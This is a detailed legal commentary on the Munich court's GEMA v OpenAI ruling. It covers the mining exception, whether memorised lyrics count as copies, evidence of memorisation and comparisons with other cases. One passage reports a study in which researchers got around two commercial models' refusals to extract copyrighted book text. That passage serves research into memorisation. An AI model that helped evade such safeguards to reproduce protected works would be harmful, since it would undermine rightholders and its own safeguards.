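If the court had followed Dornis and Stober, GEMA could have challenged the training itself. OpenAI had admitted that the lyrics were in the training data, and no mining exception would have excused the copying, even if the model had memorized none of them. GEMA would still have faced a territorial problem, since German and European copyright law, as Dornis and Stober accept, does not reach training abroad. They rely instead on the works reproduced inside the model. In their view, a provider makes those works available to the public by offering the model in Germany. Even the broadest case against OpenAI would therefore have depended a good deal on what the parameters contained.

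## The court's view: copies that prepare the data are allowed, copies left in the model are not

In the Munich court's view, the exception depends on what each copy is for. A developer may copy works to analyse them, but a lyric that remains in the model after the analysis is a separate copy, which the general mining exception does not cover. The judges explain this in paragraphs 191 to 211 of the judgment, using the division of the process they introduced in paragraph 166.

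### The three phases

Legal writers disagree about whether models contain copies and whether the exception covers them. In paragraph 166, LG München I put this down partly to the different facts they assume. The judges therefore separated copies that merely convert a work into digital form or serve its analysis from copies that stay in the model. They also set out the process in order of time:

- **Phase 1:** the developer extracts the material and converts it into a machine-readable format, which produces the training data.
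- **Phase 2:** software analyses the data and enriches it with "meta-information". The court equates this with training the model.
- **Phase 3:** people use the trained model through prompts and outputs.

The court took this scheme from a 2016 article by the legal scholar Gerald Spindler and from the Hamburg regional court's 2024 LAION ruling. It fits older kinds of mining better than training GPT-4. A researcher who tags every verb in a collection of newspaper articles enriches the data with meta-information, but training a language model adjusts the model's parameters and leaves the training files unchanged. The result doesn't depend on the phrase about enriching data, though.

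The term "pre-training" can also mislead. *GEMA vs. OpenAI* (Förster, 2026), a set of lecture slides by a German law professor, uses it for Phase 1, including the splitting of text into tokens. Machine-learning researchers use it for the first and largest stage of training, when the model learns to predict the next token, which belongs to Phase 2. The judgment's description of the technology, in paragraph 15, uses it for both. A statement that the exception covers "pre-training" could therefore refer to either phase.

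GEMA's claim about the models concerned Phase 2, the training. The court held in paragraph 205 that the copies in the models arose during training, in addition to the ones OpenAI had made for its dataset. CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI*, a law firm's summary, describes the disputed acts as coming after training, which is right only for the outputs.

### Why miners may copy without paying

The court started from the premise, in paragraph 194, that copyright does not restrict the automated analysis of works, so only the copying needed for it requires an exception. In paragraph 195, the judges explained that the law allows these preparatory copies because they exist only for the later analysis. They therefore do not affect the author's exploitation interests, meaning the interest in controlling and earning money from uses of the work. The court used a term from the legal literature for this, "technischer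 Werkgenuss", a merely technical enjoyment of the work in which no one reads the lyric or sings along to it. Because the author's interests are unaffected, the statute requires no payment.

This reasoning helped OpenAI at first. In paragraphs 196 to 200, the court applied it to AI training and concluded that the exception covers copies made to prepare a training corpus.

The same reasoning worked against OpenAI. If miners may copy for free because their copies do not affect rightholders' exploitation interests, that justification fails for a copy that does. In the court's view, a model that contains a lyric and can output it for any user is such a copy. But Section 44b does not expressly require that a copy be harmless, so the judges had to derive that limit from its text. They relied on the definition of mining and the purpose for which a miner may copy.

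### Information about a lyric and the lyric itself

Mining gathers information, and the court counts even syntax and word choice as information (paragraph 202). A model may therefore learn from "36 Grad" that "noch" often comes before a comparative such as "heißer" (hotter), that pop choruses tend to rhyme in pairs, and that fans are associated with heat.

The court held that when training reproduces works as well as extracting information from them, the reproduction is not text and data mining (paragraph 193). It found that OpenAI had gone beyond mining because it had not only evaluated the lyrics but copied them completely into the model's parameters (paragraph 203), and a complete lyric is more than mere information.

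The court confirmed this distinction in its judgment against the music generator Suno on 31 July 2026. LG München I (2026, para. 291) held that the statistical relationships a model learns are patterns, which Section 44b(1) gives as an example of the information a miner may seek. That answers Stieper's question of whether a model that uses patterns to generate text gathers information from the works. The court again held that the exception does not cover songs memorised in the model.

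The court considers whether the parameters hold something that copyright protects. This is a legal distinction, because statistically a memorised chorus is also a pattern, just an extremely strong one in which each word makes the next almost certain. The protected material need not be a whole song. Copyright also covers parts of a work that are original in themselves, and the judges found the first four lines of "Männer", only 15 words, original enough. The word "completely" in paragraph 203 is therefore stronger than the court needed, and stronger than some of the outputs could support on their own.

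### Copies "for the purposes of" mining

The second limit is that Article 4(1) requires a copy to serve the purpose of mining. In paragraph 206, the court read the German version as also requiring that the copy be necessary for mining. A lyric in the parameters is left over from an analysis that is already finished. The court repeated its key sentence in the Suno case, and Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* translates it as "reproductions within the model do not serve the purpose of further data analysis".

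OpenAI weakened its case by telling the court that its models were not designed to regenerate training data and that any copies in them were unintended. The judges replied in paragraph 211 that, on that account, OpenAI had not made the copies for mining. But their decision did not depend on intention, because even copies stored deliberately would have served no further analysis and so would have fallen outside the exception.

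The court refused a more innovation-friendly reading because it considered this wording clear. It also refused to extend the exception by analogy, because copies in a model harm authors' interests in a way that preparatory copies do not.

It found further support in three of the directive's recitals, which it discussed in paragraph 207:

- Recital 3 calls for a high level of copyright protection as well as rules fit for the future.
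- Under Recital 8, anyone who cannot rely on an exception needs the rightsholder's permission.
- Under Recital 18, rightsholders should remain able to license uses that fall outside certain exceptions.

Recital 3 is the most useful of the three recitals. The court had already cited its call for future-proof rules in OpenAI's favour, but the same recital also shows that lawmakers did not want new technology to prevail over authors in every case. The other two add little. Recital 8 describes what happens when no exception applies, but whether one applied was the point in dispute. The passage from Recital 18 refers to the research mining exception and older exceptions, not to the general mining exception. The argument from the words "for the purposes of" is much stronger than the one from the recitals.

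Suno later argued that the mining exception was meant to permit every copy that accompanies mining, and cited the German legislature's reasons for an earlier rule on mining for scientific research. The court rejected this argument in paragraph 298 of the Suno ruling. It wrote that the earlier rule applied only to research, and that it was unclear why the reasons for a national statute should be relevant to an EU directive.

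It is fair to object that national materials reveal nothing about the directive, but that objection removes some of the court's support as well as Suno's. In both judgments, the court cites the same page of the same German document for its premise that automated analysis is free. It also relies on the German reasons for Section 44b to show that the exception extends to machine learning. The objection does not affect the argument from the wording of Article 4.

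Suno also relied on the AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models to respect opt-outs under the directive. In the court's view, the Act refers to the mining exception without changing its scope. The exception therefore still covers copies in Phase 1 but not copies that remain in the model.

### Following the chorus of "36 Grad"

The chorus of "36 Grad" shows how the court's reasoning applies at each stage. It has 25 words in four lines and begins "36 Grad und es wird noch heißer" (36 degrees and it's getting even hotter). In paragraph 246, the court held that these few words are protected even without the rest of the song, because of their rhymes and repetition, the way they turn oppressive heat into a good mood, and a line that reverses the saying that life is hard. Copying the chorus alone is therefore enough for an infringement.

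| Stage | Does a copy arise? | Does the general mining exception cover it? | Paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crawler saves a web page with the chorus | Yes | In principle | 193, 195 |
| Software converts the text into a training file | Yes | In principle | 195, 200 |
| The model learns general patterns from the chorus | No | It needs no exception | 194, 202 |
| The parameters come to hold the chorus | Yes | No, because the copy serves no further analysis | 203–206, 211 |
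| ChatGPT shows the chorus and saves the chat | Yes | No, because the copies do not serve mining | 274, 282 |
| OpenAI makes the chorus available through ChatGPT | This infringes a different right | No, because the exception permits only copying | 261, 283 |

Suppose a crawler saves a page with the chorus from a lyrics website. Software then removes the menus and advertisements and turns the words into numbered tokens. The file looks nothing like a song, but it is still a copy because the reproduction right covers works in altered form. "In principle" in the table means that the exception's conditions must also be met, above all lawful access and the absence of a valid reservation of rights. The court did not examine either condition for these copies.

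During training, a computer loads the numbers into its memory, which creates another short-lived copy of the text, and the training program makes "heißer" slightly more probable after "36 Grad und es wird noch". The judges treated storage in working memory as a preparatory act belonging to Phase 1, even though a computer must also load the text throughout Phase 2. Their reasoning suggests that the exception also covers the copies made during training, because they directly serve the analysis, but GEMA did not ask for a decision on them.

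A popular chorus appears on many websites, so the program may repeatedly adjust the parameters towards the same 25 words. Once the model can reproduce them, the court considers it to contain a copy. No single adjustment marks this change, and the court did not have to find one because it compared the lyrics in the training data with the finished model's answers.

This is probably the hardest part of the court's approach to apply in practice. The same training procedure teaches the model rules of grammar and stores the chorus in its parameters, so developers have to check what the model retained to tell whether they stayed within the exception.

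GEMA's lawyers then asked for the chorus, and ChatGPT gave it word for word. According to paragraph 274, this created at least two more copies, one in the working memory of the user's device and one on the cloud servers where OpenAI keeps the chat history. The judges attributed both to OpenAI rather than the user, because OpenAI had chosen the training data and designed the model, while the prompt was too simple to determine the content of the answer. They accepted that a user who provokes an output with elaborate instructions might be responsible for the copy instead.

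The court rejected the exception for the copies in the chatbot's answers, noting that OpenAI had not even explained how an answer to a user could serve text and data mining (paragraph 282). Besides displaying the chorus, OpenAI had infringed by making it available to the public, since anyone could retrieve it through the chatbot. The mining exceptions do not cover that act, whatever its purpose (paragraph 283). An operator would therefore need another justification for making a lyric available, even if an appeal court found the copy in the parameters lawful.

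The court also rejected three other exceptions for the outputs. A quotation must engage with the quoted work, for example to support or criticise a statement, and the judges held that a model cannot do this. They said much the same of pastiche, an artistic treatment of an existing work. Private copying is open only to natural persons, which rules out OpenAI's two companies.

ChatGPT's output combined the real chorus with a first verse it had invented, but the invented verse did not help OpenAI. The judges treated the verse and chorus as a single output and held that the verse did not make the real chorus unrecognisable (paragraph 247).

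### What the court did not decide

The court said that the mining exceptions apply in principle to the training of models (paragraph 193) and cover copies made to prepare the training corpus (paragraph 200). It added that these copies were not in dispute. Reports that the court required a licence for all AI training on protected works are common but wrong.

The mistake may come from the headnote at the top of the published judgment, a short summary written by an editor rather than the judges. According to the headnote, the exception covers the creation of training data but not "the training of the model". Paragraph 193 of the judgment excludes only the works that training reproduces in the model. A reader who stops at the headnote could easily conclude that the court had ruled against training as a whole.

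The order against OpenAI is narrow too. LG München I prohibited the companies from reproducing the nine lyrics in language models without GEMA's consent, and from reproducing them or making them available in a chatbot's outputs. It did not prohibit them from including the lyrics in a training dataset. On this wording, OpenAI would not violate the order by training a model on the lyrics if the model retained none of them.

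The misreport is partly true, because the court added in paragraph 209 that the exception does not cover training on protected works if memorisation is technically unavoidable. The court also did not declare OpenAI's dataset lawful. Its comments on Phase 1 were not needed to decide the case, and it did not test the dataset against the exception's conditions. CMS considers the status of acts directly connected with training still unclear.

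The Munich court's ruling against Suno does not mean that AI training fails under Section 44b, the German mining exception. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* accurately summarises the ruling as a finding that "AI music training and outputs infringe copyright", but the court judged the training copies under American law because Suno had made them in the United States, according to SKW Schwarz's *KI-Flash* (2026). It rejected the fair use defence partly because Suno had circumvented YouTube's copy protection to obtain the songs and because its outputs closely resembled them. The court has yet to decide a dispute over training copies under Section 44b.

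In June 2025 GEMA asked the Munich court to refer the matter to the Court of Justice. As a court of first instance, it was free to decline, and it did. It held in paragraph 311 that the case fell so clearly outside Article 4 that a referral was unnecessary. Yet in paragraph 233, when discussing whether OpenAI had been negligent, the judges agree with OpenAI that the highest courts have not settled the scope of the mining exceptions and that there is no clear prevailing opinion. The two statements are hard to reconcile. The judges knew that other lawyers had doubts, but may have had none themselves.

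They also trusted the Court of Justice to deal with the central problem of training in Like Company v Google, which was already pending. That may not happen, because Advocate General Szpunar has advised the Court not to answer the questions on training.

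## Whether lyrics held in a model's parameters are a copy

The general mining exception matters only if the models' parameters contain copies of the lyrics. Without such copies, GEMA's claim over the models would have failed, leaving only its claim over the chatbot's answers.

LG München I therefore addressed this point before the exceptions. In paragraphs 165 to 190 of the judgment, the court considers whether the nine lyrics were in GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and then whether their presence there is a reproduction. Evidence about how models work can settle the first question, which is factual, but the second is a legal question that depends on how broadly the law defines a copy.

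### OpenAI's denial

OpenAI told the court that the training data had helped to shape the model's parameters (paragraph 96), but objected that no identifiable data record in the model embodies a lyric. It argued that with every earlier technology one could objectively identify the data that represented a work, even if that data was scattered in fragments, whereas in a language model no single parameter or group of parameters represents a particular text.

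OpenAI also argued that the probabilities GEMA relied on do not exist until someone types a prompt. A model at rest is a long list of numbers, none of which is the probability that "heißer" follows "noch". The software calculates that probability while it processes a prompt, and the result depends on the prompt. On this view, the lyrics are not in the model and first appear in its answer.

This is a fair description of the technology, but it doesn't show that the parameters contain no copy of the lyrics. The parameters stay the same after training, and together with the prompt they determine the probabilities. So whatever makes "heißer" almost certain after the preceding words of the chorus is already in the parameters before anyone asks for the song. An MP3 file is likewise a copy of a song, even though the player calculates the sound wave only when someone presses play.

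OpenAI's better argument is the contrast between GPT-4 and earlier technologies. An engineer can find the part of an MP3 file that holds a song's second verse, but OpenAI argued that nobody can find the part of GPT-4 that does.

OpenAI's other objections concerned proof. It said GEMA had given no specific facts about storage in the model, and that no general rule of experience justifies inferring a stored copy from an output. It also said it had explained its models fully enough and owed GEMA no further details.

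### Proof by comparing lyrics with outputs

The court inferred the contents of the models from their outputs. In paragraph 171, it described two ways to prove memorisation. If the training data is known, one can compare it with the model's output, provided the prompts are simple and the matching text is long enough. If the training data is not known, researchers measure how certain the model's predictions are.

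One such measure is perplexity. For a text of *n* tokens whose probabilities are *p_1* to *p_n*, it is

*perplexity = (p_1 × p_2 × … × p_n)^(−1/n)*

Memorised text has an unusually low perplexity. If every token has a probability of 0.99, the perplexity is about 1.01, close to the minimum of 1. If every token has a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens at each step.

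The court did not need this second method, because OpenAI had admitted that the lyrics were in its training data. The court compared the lyrics with the model's answers to GEMA's questions and found them clearly recognisable in those answers.

Online search was switched off, so the only other possible source of the lyrics was the user. GEMA's questions contained hardly any of the lyrics, and the custom agents' instructions didn't contain them either.

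As evidence that a user can provoke such outputs, OpenAI gave the court a riddle. ChatGPT had to answer 13 questions with one word each and join the answers into a sentence. One question asked for the result of six times six. Another asked for the surname of Manuel, the goalkeeper in Germany's 2014 World Cup win, because "Neuer" also means "new". A third asked for the abbreviation of the Bank for International Settlements, BIS, because "bis" is German for "until". The answers produced fragments from the choruses of "Atemlos" and "36 Grad".

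The judges agreed that users can provoke outputs but thought OpenAI's example, a riddle, supported GEMA (paragraphs 173 and 174). OpenAI had needed more than 170 words of instructions to obtain 13 words of lyrics, and its questions led away from the meaning of the songs, whereas GEMA had obtained whole choruses by asking for them. The riddle also contained the lyric in disguise, so a model that had never encountered either song could have solved it. OpenAI's instructions therefore provoked the output in a way that GEMA's requests did not.

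ChatGPT's outputs do not prove that the lyrics were in the model. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* objects that all the evidence concerned what ChatGPT can output, and that the court added assumptions about what this reveals about the parameters. That is accurate, but courts and researchers often have to infer what they cannot observe directly. The objection would be much stronger if the outputs had another plausible explanation.

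### Why the court ruled out chance

In paragraph 175, the court rejected coincidence as an alternative explanation because the lyrics were too long and complex, citing Cooper and Grimmelmann's article *The Files are in the Computer*. The court gave no calculation, but a simple one shows why length matters.

Take a refrain of 40 tokens in which each correct token has the same probability *p*. The probability of the whole refrain is then *p*^40:

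| Probability of each correct token | Probability of the whole refrain | Average number of attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | about 0.67 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | about 0.015 | 68 |
| 0.5 | about 9 in 10 trillion | 1.1 trillion |

These numbers are illustrative, since the court did not measure the probabilities in GPT-4. The top row corresponds to GEMA's description of memorised text. In the bottom row, the model predicts each word quite well but would practically never produce the refrain, even if prompted repeatedly.

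The middle row is relevant to OpenAI's complaint about repeated attempts. At a probability of 0.9 per token, someone who asked 68 times would have about a 64 per cent chance of seeing the exact refrain at least once. Repeated attempts can therefore produce an otherwise rare output, but even this requires the model to strongly favour one sequence of 40 tokens, which is hard to explain without memorisation if the wording is unusual.

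The result also depends on the temperature setting. Suppose that at each step there are only two possible tokens, and that at a temperature of 1 the correct one has a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares both numbers and rescales them, so the correct token's probability rises to 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01), or about 0.988. The chance of producing the whole refrain then rises from 1.5 per cent to about 61 per cent with the same parameters. How often a model regurgitates a text is therefore an imperfect measure of what its parameters hold.

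A second alternative to memorisation is that the text is predictable. A good language model will complete a proverb, as most German speakers could, without having memorised any particular document. This explanation is less plausible the more original the wording is, and the court had found even the short passages original enough for copyright.

The invented verses fit this account too. People quote a song's verses much less often than its chorus, so a model may predict the chorus with near certainty but spread its predictions for the verses over many possible words. In that case it will reproduce the chorus and generate new verses. This supports OpenAI's claim that the models did not hold every lyric in full, but it is not a defence for the parts they did hold.

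### From memorised text to a legal copy

After finding the lyrics in the models, the court applied the two-part German test for a reproduction. It asked whether the lyrics were "physically fixed" in the models and whether people could perceive them, at least indirectly.

The judges relied on the breadth of the EU definition to find that the lyrics were fixed in the model's parameters (paragraph 183). They considered it irrelevant that the parameters express the lyrics only as probabilities. It was enough that training had enabled the model to generate likely token sequences that recognisably reproduce the lyrics.

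The court supported this by comparing the model to two file formats. An MP3 file is still a copy of the music even though it discards the parts of a recording that people cannot hear, which answers the objection that a model does not preserve the text exactly. A progressive JPEG, which a browser can first display as a blurred picture and then sharpen, scatters information about each part of the picture through the file (paragraph 184). This answers the objection that the lyric is spread across many parameters.

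Neither comparison is perfect. Standard software turns any MP3 or JPEG file back into the same sound or picture every time. No comparable procedure reliably recovers all the texts in a chatbot's training data. The chatbot may recite one song correctly, distort another and invent a third, and nobody can list in advance which texts it will recite. The comparisons show that something can be compressed and scattered and still be a copy, but they do not establish that a model is the same kind of thing as a compressed file.

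The judges rejected OpenAI's demand for an identifiable data record more directly. In paragraph 185, they held that the law does not require anyone to pinpoint a lyric's location in the model. Some legal writers had derived such a requirement from judgments of the Court of Justice, including one that refused to treat the taste of a spreadable cheese as a copyright work because people cannot identify it precisely and objectively. The Munich court replied that the cheese case concerned what counts as a work and did not narrow what counts as a copy of one. Nobody disputed that the nine lyrics were precise enough to be works.

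This is a good answer on the case law, but OpenAI's argument also had a practical side. If no one can locate a text in the parameters, it is hard to confirm that the text is there, remove it, or show that it has gone. The court's approach leaves the developer to deal with these difficulties. In paragraph 186, the court held that it did not need to decide how memorisation works in detail, and that it made no difference whether the process was called storing, copying or, in OpenAI's wording, reflecting what the model had learned.

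The perception requirement was easier to meet, since a copy counts even if people need a device to perceive it. Here the devices were a chatbot and a screen, and simple questions were enough to bring up the lyrics (paragraph 189). OpenAI argued that people must be able to perceive the lyrics repeatedly, because the German statute mentions "repeatable" playback for recordings. The judges answered that the legislature added that phrase in 1965 only to make clear that the statute covered records and tapes. In any case, GEMA's second series of chats had produced further outputs for all nine songs.

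In the same paragraph, the court added that a copy would exist even if perceiving the work took special knowledge, such as full access to the model's parameters, and noted that a leading German commentary disagrees. The court did not need this point to reach its result, because anyone with access to ChatGPT could ask for the songs. If the point is right, lyrics held in a model would still be a copy even if the developer had the chatbot refuse to recite them.

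Conventus Law reports that the Munich court has since applied the same reasoning to music in the Suno case. A binding answer would have to come from the Court of Justice of the European Union, which says the Hungarian court in Like Company v Google asked whether training on press publications falls within the publisher's reproduction right. Szpunar discusses "the trained model in itself" under a heading stating that training involves acts of reproduction, but advises against ruling on the point.

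### How much text models memorise

The court treated memorisation as an established finding of computer science. The oldest study it cited for this is *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021) by Carlini and colleagues, who extracted hundreds of verbatim passages from GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. The study showed that memorisation happens, but in a model far smaller than those in the case. The court's source for the idea that repetition in the training data causes memorisation was a 2024 study of models that write computer code.

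In 2025, Cooper and colleagues examined open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They extracted whole copyrighted books almost word for word from one of these models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, after giving it a short piece of the original text. One of the books was the first Harry Potter novel, which is more than 300 pages long.

An expert got a different result from the same model family in the American case against Meta that Judge Chhabria decided in June 2025. The expert tried to make Llama reproduce the claimants' books but, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), could not get more than fifty words and punctuation marks from any model. Both results can be correct, because they concern different books. Memorisation varies greatly from one text to another, so evidence that a model holds one famous book does little to show whether it holds another.

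Open-weight models also have fewer safeguards than the commercial services that most people use, so in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four commercial models in August and September 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. They gave each model the opening words of a book, asked it to continue the text exactly, and repeated the request for as long as it complied. Two models complied without further effort. The other two refused at first, and the researchers had to get around their safeguards.

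The researchers compared each model's output with the real book and calculated what share of the book it reproduced in long, nearly exact passages. For the first Harry Potter novel, the share ranged from about 4 per cent to nearly the whole book, depending on the model. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which refused to continue after the first chapter, had the lowest share.

Most of the experiments produced far less. Ahmed and colleagues tried eleven books still in copyright, most of them chosen because Llama was known to have memorised them well, and usually recovered no more than a tenth of the text. They also warn against ranking the four models by these results, because they used different settings for each.

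These findings make the Munich court's factual conclusion more plausible. If commercial models can hold hundreds of pages of a popular novel, it would not be surprising for one to hold the chorus of a German Christmas song. The findings also show why a model's refusal to reproduce a text is weak evidence that it has not memorised it. GPT-4.1's low score may mean that it had memorised little of the book or that its safeguards worked, and the output alone does not show which.

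### How copyright disputes misread the research

Some researchers who documented memorisation are unhappy with how people use their findings. A. Feder Cooper took part in both book studies, and the Munich court cited Cooper's article. Cooper published a sharp criticism of this use in September 2026, after claimants and possible claimants asked about a paper they wanted to use in court.

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reported that modified versions of commercial models could reproduce up to 85 to 90 per cent of a book. Cooper (2026) argues in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that the measurement behind this figure is invalid. The original study split each book into excerpts, summarised each one in detail, and had the model write 100 versions from each summary. It counted any run of five or more words that also appeared anywhere in the book.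 For a book with 300 excerpts, the model would generate 30,000 texts, which together are about 100 times as long as the book.

With so much material, ordinary phrases such as "two cups on the table" will match by coincidence. The summaries could also reveal some of the original wording. Cooper accepts that the study found some genuine memorisation, including passages of hundreds of consecutive words, but objects to the much larger headline figure.

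According to Cooper, the accepted minimum in the field is a match of 50 tokens, or roughly 37 English words. The usual test gives the model the first half of a 100-token passage from the training data and checks whether it produces the second half exactly.

By this standard, GEMA's evidence was uneven. The exact passages from "36 Grad" and "Männer" are 25 and 15 words long, which is too short even if German words tend to use more tokens than English ones. Soon after the ruling, Wyczik similarly criticised the court for relying on small fragments and called for more systematic evidence, including repeated extraction, longer passages and measurements of the probabilities themselves.

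However, the short matches are stronger evidence than their length suggests. The 50-token minimum guards against common phrases and against prompts that leak the answer. GEMA's lawyers asked for a song by name and received lines from it, and the title was the only part of the lyric in their question. They did not search thousands of outputs for any matching words. Still, 15 correct words surrounded by invented text are rather thin proof that a model contains "Männer", and OpenAI has reason to press this point on appeal. The objection hardly affects songs such as "Atemlos" and "Bochum", for which the chatbot reproduced large parts of the lyrics.

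Cooper also separates three ideas that people often confuse in copyright disputes. Memorisation concerns the model, extraction concerns its outputs, and market substitution concerns whether someone could use the output instead of buying the original. Proving one does not automatically prove the others. This distinction supports GEMA in its dispute with OpenAI over what "memorisation" means, because in Cooper's account the weights store the text in some form, and a model can memorise text that nobody manages to extract.

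Others think that even proven memorisation should not count as copying. In *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026), the computer scientists and lawyers Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues argue that deriving a text from a model does not establish that the model holds a copy. They point out that the user also contributes by choosing the prompt and supplying information, as when the 2025 study extracted passages from *The Great Gatsby* by prompting with other passages from the novel.

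They give the example of an encrypted PDF to which nobody has the key. It contains the same amount of information as the readable version, but they argue that it is not a copy, because no one can retrieve the work. They also mention experiments that reconstruct images from brain scans. These show that the brain holds information about a picture, but hardly anyone would conclude that the viewer's head contains a copy of it.

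Carlini, the lead researcher of the 2021 study, gives three caveats. Extraction research mainly examined leaks of personal information, it does not describe how models behave on average, and its results are lower limits rather than estimates of how much a model has memorised. The last caveat does not help developers, because it means models may hold more text than the studies found.

Haviv and colleagues are right that researchers' results do not decide what the law means by a copy. But their comparison to an encrypted file is weaker against the court's finding on the nine lyrics, because ChatGPT works as the key and anyone can use it. GEMA's prompts also contained none of the prior text that makes some extraction experiments hard to interpret. The comparison is stronger against the court's broader view that a copy exists even if people need full access to the parameters to perceive it.

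Wyczik proposes a narrower test, under which a copy exists only if people can perceive it through normal use of the medium. This would exclude text that only a specialist could recover. The test probably would not have helped OpenAI, because asking a chatbot for a song's lyrics is a normal way to use it.

Wyczik also argues against treating models as copies because, given their limited capacity, they cannot store entire works verbatim. Wyczik cites an estimate by Morris and colleagues (2025) that language models store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with one billion parameters could hold about 450 megabytes of memorised information, whereas its training data may amount to hundreds of gigabytes or more.

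The estimate shows that a model cannot store all of its training data, but nobody in the case had claimed that it did. A lyric of 1,500 characters takes up about 1.5 kilobytes as plain text, so 450 megabytes would hold 300,000 lyrics, far more than the nine GEMA sued over. If a model stores a few popular texts very well and most others hardly at all, the average storage per training text does not show whether it contains those nine.

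### Getty Images v Stability AI

The size argument also came up in an English case that had a different result. On 4 November 2025, a week before the Munich ruling, the High Court of England and Wales held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" of photographs belonging to the picture agency Getty Images. Wyczik contrasts this with the Munich judgment. The two courts disagreed to some extent, but they answered different questions on very different evidence.

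William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI* explains that by the end of the trial, Getty's remaining copyright claim was for secondary infringement. The claim was that Stability AI had imported an infringing article, the model, rather than that it had reproduced works in the United Kingdom. Under the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, an imported article can be an infringing copy if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright.

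Getty relied on this rule to argue that producing Stable Diffusion's weights had involved copying its photographs, that this would have been unlawful in the United Kingdom, and that the resulting model was therefore an infringing copy even if no photograph remained in it. Getty did not claim that the model stored its photographs, and if the argument had succeeded, it would not have needed to prove memorisation.

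The High Court accepted that an "article" can be intangible, such as software. But according to Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims*, the court held that an infringing copy must be or contain a reproduction within the meaning of Section 17 of the Act. That section defines copying to include electronic storage in any medium.

The judge compared the model with a computer's memory chip, which an earlier case had treated as an infringing copy only while it held the copied data. The crucial passage, quoted in *Copyright infringement and AI* (Sookman, 2025), describes training as "the exposure of model weights to infringing copies" and concludes that this exposure does not make the model an infringing copy. It was not enough that Stability AI had copied the photographs while making the model.

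GEMA did not have this problem, because it relied directly on the reproduction right and claimed that the models still contained the lyrics. The Munich court also required the work to be present in the parameters, so it would probably have rejected Getty's theory too.

The evidence differed even more than the statutes. Taylor Wessing quotes the High Court's finding that there was "no evidence of any Copyright Work having been 'memorized'". The judge accepted that memorisation can occur, such as with watermarks on a great many training images. Stable Diffusion had sometimes generated pictures with Getty's watermark, but a watermark is not one of the photographs, and Getty pursued its claim over the watermarks under trade mark law. In Munich, OpenAI had admitted training on the lyrics, and GEMA could show them in the chatbot's answers.

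The High Court also heard that the training dataset, at about 220 terabytes, was roughly 64,000 times larger than the model's weights, at 3.44 gigabytes. Like Wyczik's estimate, this shows that the model could not have stored everything. This evidence was more persuasive in London because Getty had not identified any photograph that the model might have stored.

Taylor Wessing concludes that the two courts took comparable approaches and differed on proof, which explains most of the difference between the rulings but perhaps not all of it. The High Court adopted the experts' explanation that such models learn the statistics of patterns rather than store their training data. The Munich court saw no contradiction between learning patterns and storing a text, because a sufficiently strong statistical pattern can reproduce the text. An English claimant with evidence like GEMA's could argue that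 the weights store the work electronically under Section 17. The High Court did not have to decide that argument because no one had proved memorisation.

The High Court gave Getty permission to appeal. The judge said the appeal had a real prospect of success and concerned a point of law on which "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ" (transcript, The National Archives, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*). Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026) reported that Getty was about to argue its case before the Court of Appeal.

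That appeal concerns the meaning of "infringing copy", so it cannot make up for Getty's lack of evidence of memorisation. If the court accepts Getty's interpretation, British law could become stricter than the Munich ruling in one respect, because a model trained abroad on unlicensed photographs could be an infringing copy in the United Kingdom even if its parameters held none of them.

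## Whether memorisation can count as part of mining

Even if the Munich court was right that GPT-4 and GPT-4o held copies of the nine lyrics, OpenAI could still defend the models if those copies counted as part of the mining that produced the models. The court held that they do not, because a lyric that stays in the parameters serves no further analysis.

The judges had little case law on this point. The judgment, as published on Gesetze Bayern, relies mostly on two pieces of legal writing, a 2024 article by Sesing-Wagenpfeil and a then-forthcoming commentary on Section 44b by Kaesling and Pesch. The court cites Sesing-Wagenpfeil for its central statement that copies in a model do not serve further data analysis. The appeal court may find these scholars persuasive but does not have to follow them.

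### One computation with two results

During training, the same small adjustments that teach a model which German words tend to follow each other also lead it, after enough repetition, to memorise the chorus of "36 Grad". Because analysis and storage are not separate steps, a defender of OpenAI can argue that the exception must cover all of training or none of it. On this argument, if training is lawful mining, a side effect should not make part of it unlawful.

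Wyczik similarly objects that the court undermined the purpose of the mining exceptions by treating "incidental memorization and temporary copies inherent in model training" as infringements. This is mistaken about temporary copies, since GEMA had not sued over them and the court did not treat them as infringements. The objection is fairer when applied to memorisation, because a developer cannot train a large model without some risk of it.

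The best reply is that Article 4 permits reproductions, not operations. A linguist might run a program that counts how often each word occurs in a newspaper archive and, in the same pass, writes the full text of every article to a new file. The counts are information but the file is a copy, and it would be odd if the file became lawful because the same program produced both. The court's reasoning in paragraph 205 is similar.

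Unlike the linguist, who could delete the line of code that writes the file, OpenAI has no line it can delete to prevent memorisation. This difference matters less than it first seems, because models learn from a vast number of texts they never memorise, so analysing a text does not generally require keeping it.

OpenAI could draw a better argument from theoretical work that Haviv and colleagues cite, which suggests that memorisation may be necessary for learning, even in simple problems. One result describes a case in which the model retains almost all the information in its training data. If language models work like this, memorisation is part of the analysis and not just a by-product.

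But Haviv and colleagues also point out two limits. Some of the proofs show that a model must retain some information about its training data, but not which information, so it could be protected wording or unprotected facts. The more dramatic result depends on how the data is distributed, and only someone who already knows something about that distribution can extract the information. The proofs therefore don't show that GPT-4 had to retain a Grönemeyer lyric to learn German.

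### The developer's intention

The words "for the purposes of" could also refer to the developer's aim, which in Wyczik's view is a model that generalises. On that reading, any copy that arises from an activity aimed at mining is made for mining, even if the developer didn't want that copy.

In paragraph 211, the court looked at the purpose of the copy itself, so OpenAI's intention made no difference. The wording of Article 4(1) supports this reading, because "for the purposes of text and data mining" describes the reproductions.

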